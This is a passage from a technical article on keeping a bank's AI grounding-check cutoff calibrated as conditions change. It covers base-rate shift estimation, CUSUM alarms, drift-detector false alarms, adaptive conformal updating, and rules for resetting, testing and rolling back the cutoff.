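The method works even if the detector is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the table has an inverse. With two groups, this only requires *H* and *F* to differ. But *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which runs the method continuously, warns that the inversion can amplify small errors in the table. The operator can also use average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags, or fit the base rate by maximum likelihood, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains.

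All these versions assume a pure base-rate shift. You can't test that assumption with a single flag rate, because many changes produce the same rate, but you sometimes can with the full histogram. The next table shows two different changes that each lower the flag rate to 17.2%.

| Risk score | Before | Base rate falls to 2% | Base rate stays at 10%, grounded scores fall by 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
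| Below 0 | 45.2% | 49.0% | 55.6% |
| 0 to 1 | 32.1% | 33.7% | 27.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 15.6% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| 2 or more | 7.1% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Flagged at 1.0 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Best cutoff | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

The two changes call for opposite responses. An operator who mistook the score shift for a fall in the base rate would raise the cutoff to 1.85, and errors would cost about 4,100, compared with 2,310 if the cutoff were left alone. With 10,000 answers, the operator can clearly tell the two changes apart by the share of answers that score 2 or higher.

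Some changes don't show up in the histogram. Suppose a new model's errors become subtler, so that half of its ungrounded answers now have the same score distribution as grounded ones. The histogram would look identical to one for a base rate of 5%, although the base rate is still 10%. No method that uses only scores can tell these cases apart, however much traffic it has. The bank therefore has to keep labelling passed answers even when the charts show no change.

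### Alarms from control charts

An operator can review the cutoff on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or after every label.

| Method | What it assumes | How fast it reacts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reset | Conditions change little between reviews | At the next review, or the one after | Follows chance variation in small samples |
| Reset after an alarm | The change affects the charted number | Hours for flags, days for labels | Stays quiet when bad answers score as safe |
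| Continuous updating | Labels arrive promptly and the target stays right | Gradually, with each label | Applies old labels to new conditions |

A common alarm is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its use for monitoring surgeons' results. To watch for a rise in the flag rate from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the operator keeps a running total that never goes below zero:

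$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \ln(q_1/q_0) & \text{if flagged} \\ \ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0} & \text{if passed} \end{cases}$$

To detect a doubling of the base rate to 20%, which would raise the flag rate from 22.7% to 29.5%, the bank can keep a running total that adds 0.26 for each flag and subtracts 0.09 for each pass. In normal conditions the total keeps falling back to zero. With an alarm limit of 8, the chart would detect the doubling after roughly 600 answers, or less than half a day, and give a false alarm about every 29 weeks. A second chart can detect a fall in the base rate.

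The bank could chart its labels instead. With 100 random labels a week and a similar frequency of false alarms, it would detect the same doubling after roughly 90 labels, or six days plus labelling time. This is slower, but the label chart responds to the base rate itself rather than to a change in the scores.

Real traffic varies more than it does in these calculations. A marketing email can bring in thousands of questions about one card, and Kelly and colleagues found that drift was hard to detect because the women screened differed so much from week to week. Separate charts for each type of question remove some of this variation, but they are slower, because a type with a tenth of the traffic takes about four days to supply 600 answers.

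Some popular drift alarms give far too many false alarms on small batches. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, with no change in the data. The population stability index, which compares the shares of cases in ten bands, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150 and on about two with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave false alarms on an average of less than half a day out of the 30 at every batch size. Singh also reports that a stricter significance level greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's table for small batches shows the same counts at both levels.

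Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested the whole sequence from alarm to repair on a safety classifier. They added small probes that use the classifier's internal states to estimate whether each verdict is wrong. Then they mixed in a new category of harmful material, raising its share of traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A CUSUM chart on the probes' estimates raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs where nothing had changed.

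A simpler chart, which compares the classifier's ordinary scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, did nearly as well. It also caught all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. A bank can compute the statistic from its log without access to the detector's internals.

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 items, refitted the probes and tested them on another 300. They accepted a repair if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were each no more than five points worse than before the change, and allowed up to four attempts. They accepted a repair in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. But the accepted repair raised the hit rate in only 44 of the 79, so in many cases acceptance mostly showed that the system was still within tolerance. The measured hit rates also had standard errors of three to seven points, which is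 large compared with the five-point limit.

When several changes came in succession, two never triggered an alarm. Only alarms led to labelling, so nobody could tell whether those two had been harmless. This is another reason for the bank to label some answers every week, whatever the charts show.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many model-made ones and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In tests on three tasks, one of them monitoring a language model, it raised alarms sooner and more accurately than existing methods that used only human labels or none. The method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk delays the alarm. After 50 weeks at a base rate of 10%, a jump to 20% would take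 more than 12 weeks to lift that average to 12%, even with perfect measurement.

### Updating the cutoff continuously

Adaptive conformal inference updates a conformal cutoff after every labelled case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction ranges and tested it on stock-market volatility, where each day's trading soon shows whether the last prediction was right. For a grounding check, let $m_t$ be 1 if the check missed the latest labelled ungrounded answer and 0 if it caught it. With a target miss rate α and a step size γ, the working rate changes by

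$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

The operator sets the cutoff so that a share $a_t$ of recent ungrounded answers falls below it. Each miss therefore lowers the cutoff, and each catch raises it slightly. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* labels the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

however the data change. That is an impressive guarantee for a trader with a new label every day, but a weak one for the bank. If 100 random labels a week include ten ungrounded answers, the target is 16% and the step size is 0.005, as in their experiments, it takes 338 weeks for the guarantee to come within five percentage points. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 36 weeks but makes the cutoff jump about much more, because each miss then lowers the working rate by more than four points.

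Labels also arrive late. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a delay of five steps splits the updates into five separate sequences, so the sixth setting depends on the first and not on the four in between. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to how long past errors stay informative predicted performance well for one kind of time series and less well for two others. If a search index fails for three days and labels take a week, the correction arrives after the repair and makes the cutoff wrong again. A week's delay hardly matters when the change lasts much longer, such as when customers ask about a new card all year.

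When staff label only a sample, the update can compensate for the missing labels by dividing each step by the probability of getting that label, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes. The cutoff then moves by the right amount on average, but a labelled answer that had a 1% chance of selection moves it 100 times as far as it would if staff labelled everything.

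A more basic problem is that adaptive conformal inference targets a fixed miss rate, and a base-rate shift doesn't change the miss rate at a given cutoff. If the method held misses at 16%, it would leave the cutoff at 1.0 when the base rate fell to 2%, and errors would cost 1,840 instead of 1,108. It can correct some score shifts, but it can't keep a cutoff matched to the costs when the base rate moves.

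Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, limit a different quantity, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. Their method learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each reaction counts for every cutoff that would also have let the answer through, so the system learns about many cutoffs at once. But the method assumes that users react to every answer and recognise errors. Meeting this limit can also leave a poor cutoff in place. At the original settings, 2.1% of the answers that reach the bank's customers are ungrounded. If the base rate fell to 2%, the bank could meet a 2.1% limit by blocking nothing, at a cost of 1,800.

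A rule that continuously adjusted the cutoff to match the costs would use only labelled answers scoring close to it. Each ungrounded answer would lower the cutoff by nine small steps, and each grounded one would raise it by one step. The cutoff would settle where 10% of the answers near it are ungrounded, as the cost rule requires. But only about 12 of 100 randomly chosen labelled answers score within 0.25 of the invented detector's cutoff, so the steps would have to be very small.

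### When to move the cutoff

Scheduled resets are easier to understand and audit, but they can chase chance. Suppose the bank labels 100 random answers every Friday, estimates the base rate and sets the matching cutoff for the next week. The true base rate stays at 10% throughout. Six ordinary weeks might look like this:

| Week | Ungrounded in 100 labels | New cutoff | Good answers blocked per 10,000 | Misses | Cost |
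|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.19 | 1,044 | 210 | 2,938 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.81 | 1,884 | 117 | 2,935 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 1,428 | 159 | 2,856 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.37 | 762 | 266 | 3,154 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.90 | 1,661 | 135 | 2,878 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.06 | 1,305 | 173 | 2,863 |

The average cost is only 3% above the minimum, so the resets do little direct harm. But the number of good answers blocked more than doubles after the week 5 reset. The call centre will notice the increase, and someone will attribute it to the wrong cause. The method also fails when bad answers are rare. At a base rate of 2%, 13% of weekly samples would contain no ungrounded answers, and the formula would then switch the check off.

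A safer rule requires the estimate to rest on at least 400 random labels collected since the last known change. To check that the change is also large enough to matter, the operator takes the end of the 95% interval closer to the old rate and calculates how much the best cutoff for that base rate would save. If the saving is at least 5% of the current cost, the operator moves the cutoff to the best value for the estimate itself. If the interval includes the old rate, the operator leaves the cutoff unchanged.

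| Ungrounded in 400 labels | 95% interval | Possible saving at the end closer to 10% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% to 4% | 17% | Raise the cutoff to 1.85 |
| 20 | 3% to 8% | 2% | Keep the cutoff and collect more labels |
| 36 | 6% to 12% | None | Keep the cutoff |
| 80 | 16% to 24% | 6% | Lower the cutoff to 0.59 |

If the base rate stays at 10%, chance will almost never trigger a reset under this rule. However, the rule also leaves smaller changes uncorrected. A fall to 5% could persist for months, at a cost 11% above the minimum. The numbers 400 and 5% suit this detector and this amount of traffic. A bank with cheaper labels could choose a smaller saving and use a larger sample to reach it.

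The rule is also slow at 100 labels a week. If the base rate falls to 2% halfway through a four-week period, the sample mixes both rates and contains about 24 ungrounded answers, too many to justify a reset. The bank would act only at the next review, six weeks after the change. An alarm from a chart should therefore trigger an immediate audit of 400 new answers, but not an automatic change of cutoff. The audit takes about 27 hours at four minutes per answer, so four people can finish it in a day.

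Before using those labels to move the cutoff, the operator should check whether the calibration curve still fits. If its slope has changed, the operator should refit the whole curve and apply the same 5% test to the resulting cutoff. If a broken search index caused the alarm, the operator should repair the index first.

### Trying the new cutoff and keeping a way back

Because the log contains raw scores, the operator can replay last week's traffic at the new cutoff. The change affects only answers that score between the old and new cutoffs, so those are the ones worth labelling. Suppose the base rate has fallen to 2% and the bank wants to raise the cutoff from 1.0 to 1.85. About 1,294 of 10,000 answers score in between, and 56 of those are ungrounded. Letting them all through is worthwhile because fewer than one in ten is ungrounded. If labellers checked 200 of them and found nine ungrounded,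 the interval for the ungrounded share would run from 2% to 8%, which supports the change because it is entirely below 10%.

A replay can't show how customers will react to the new cutoff. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, which creates another answer to score. For a week, the bank can compute decisions under both cutoffs on live traffic while acting only on the old one, which also tests the installation. It can then apply the new cutoff to a tenth of conversations before extending it to the rest.

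The change record should contain the old and new cutoffs, the cost ratio, the labels used to make the decision and the name of the person who approved it. It should also state what finding would justify reversing the change, for example an audit in which more than 10% of the newly passed answers are ungrounded. The operator should save the cutoff, the calibration curve and the detector version as one package. If an engineer restores last month's detector but leaves this month's cutoff in place, the bank will run a combination that nobody has tested.
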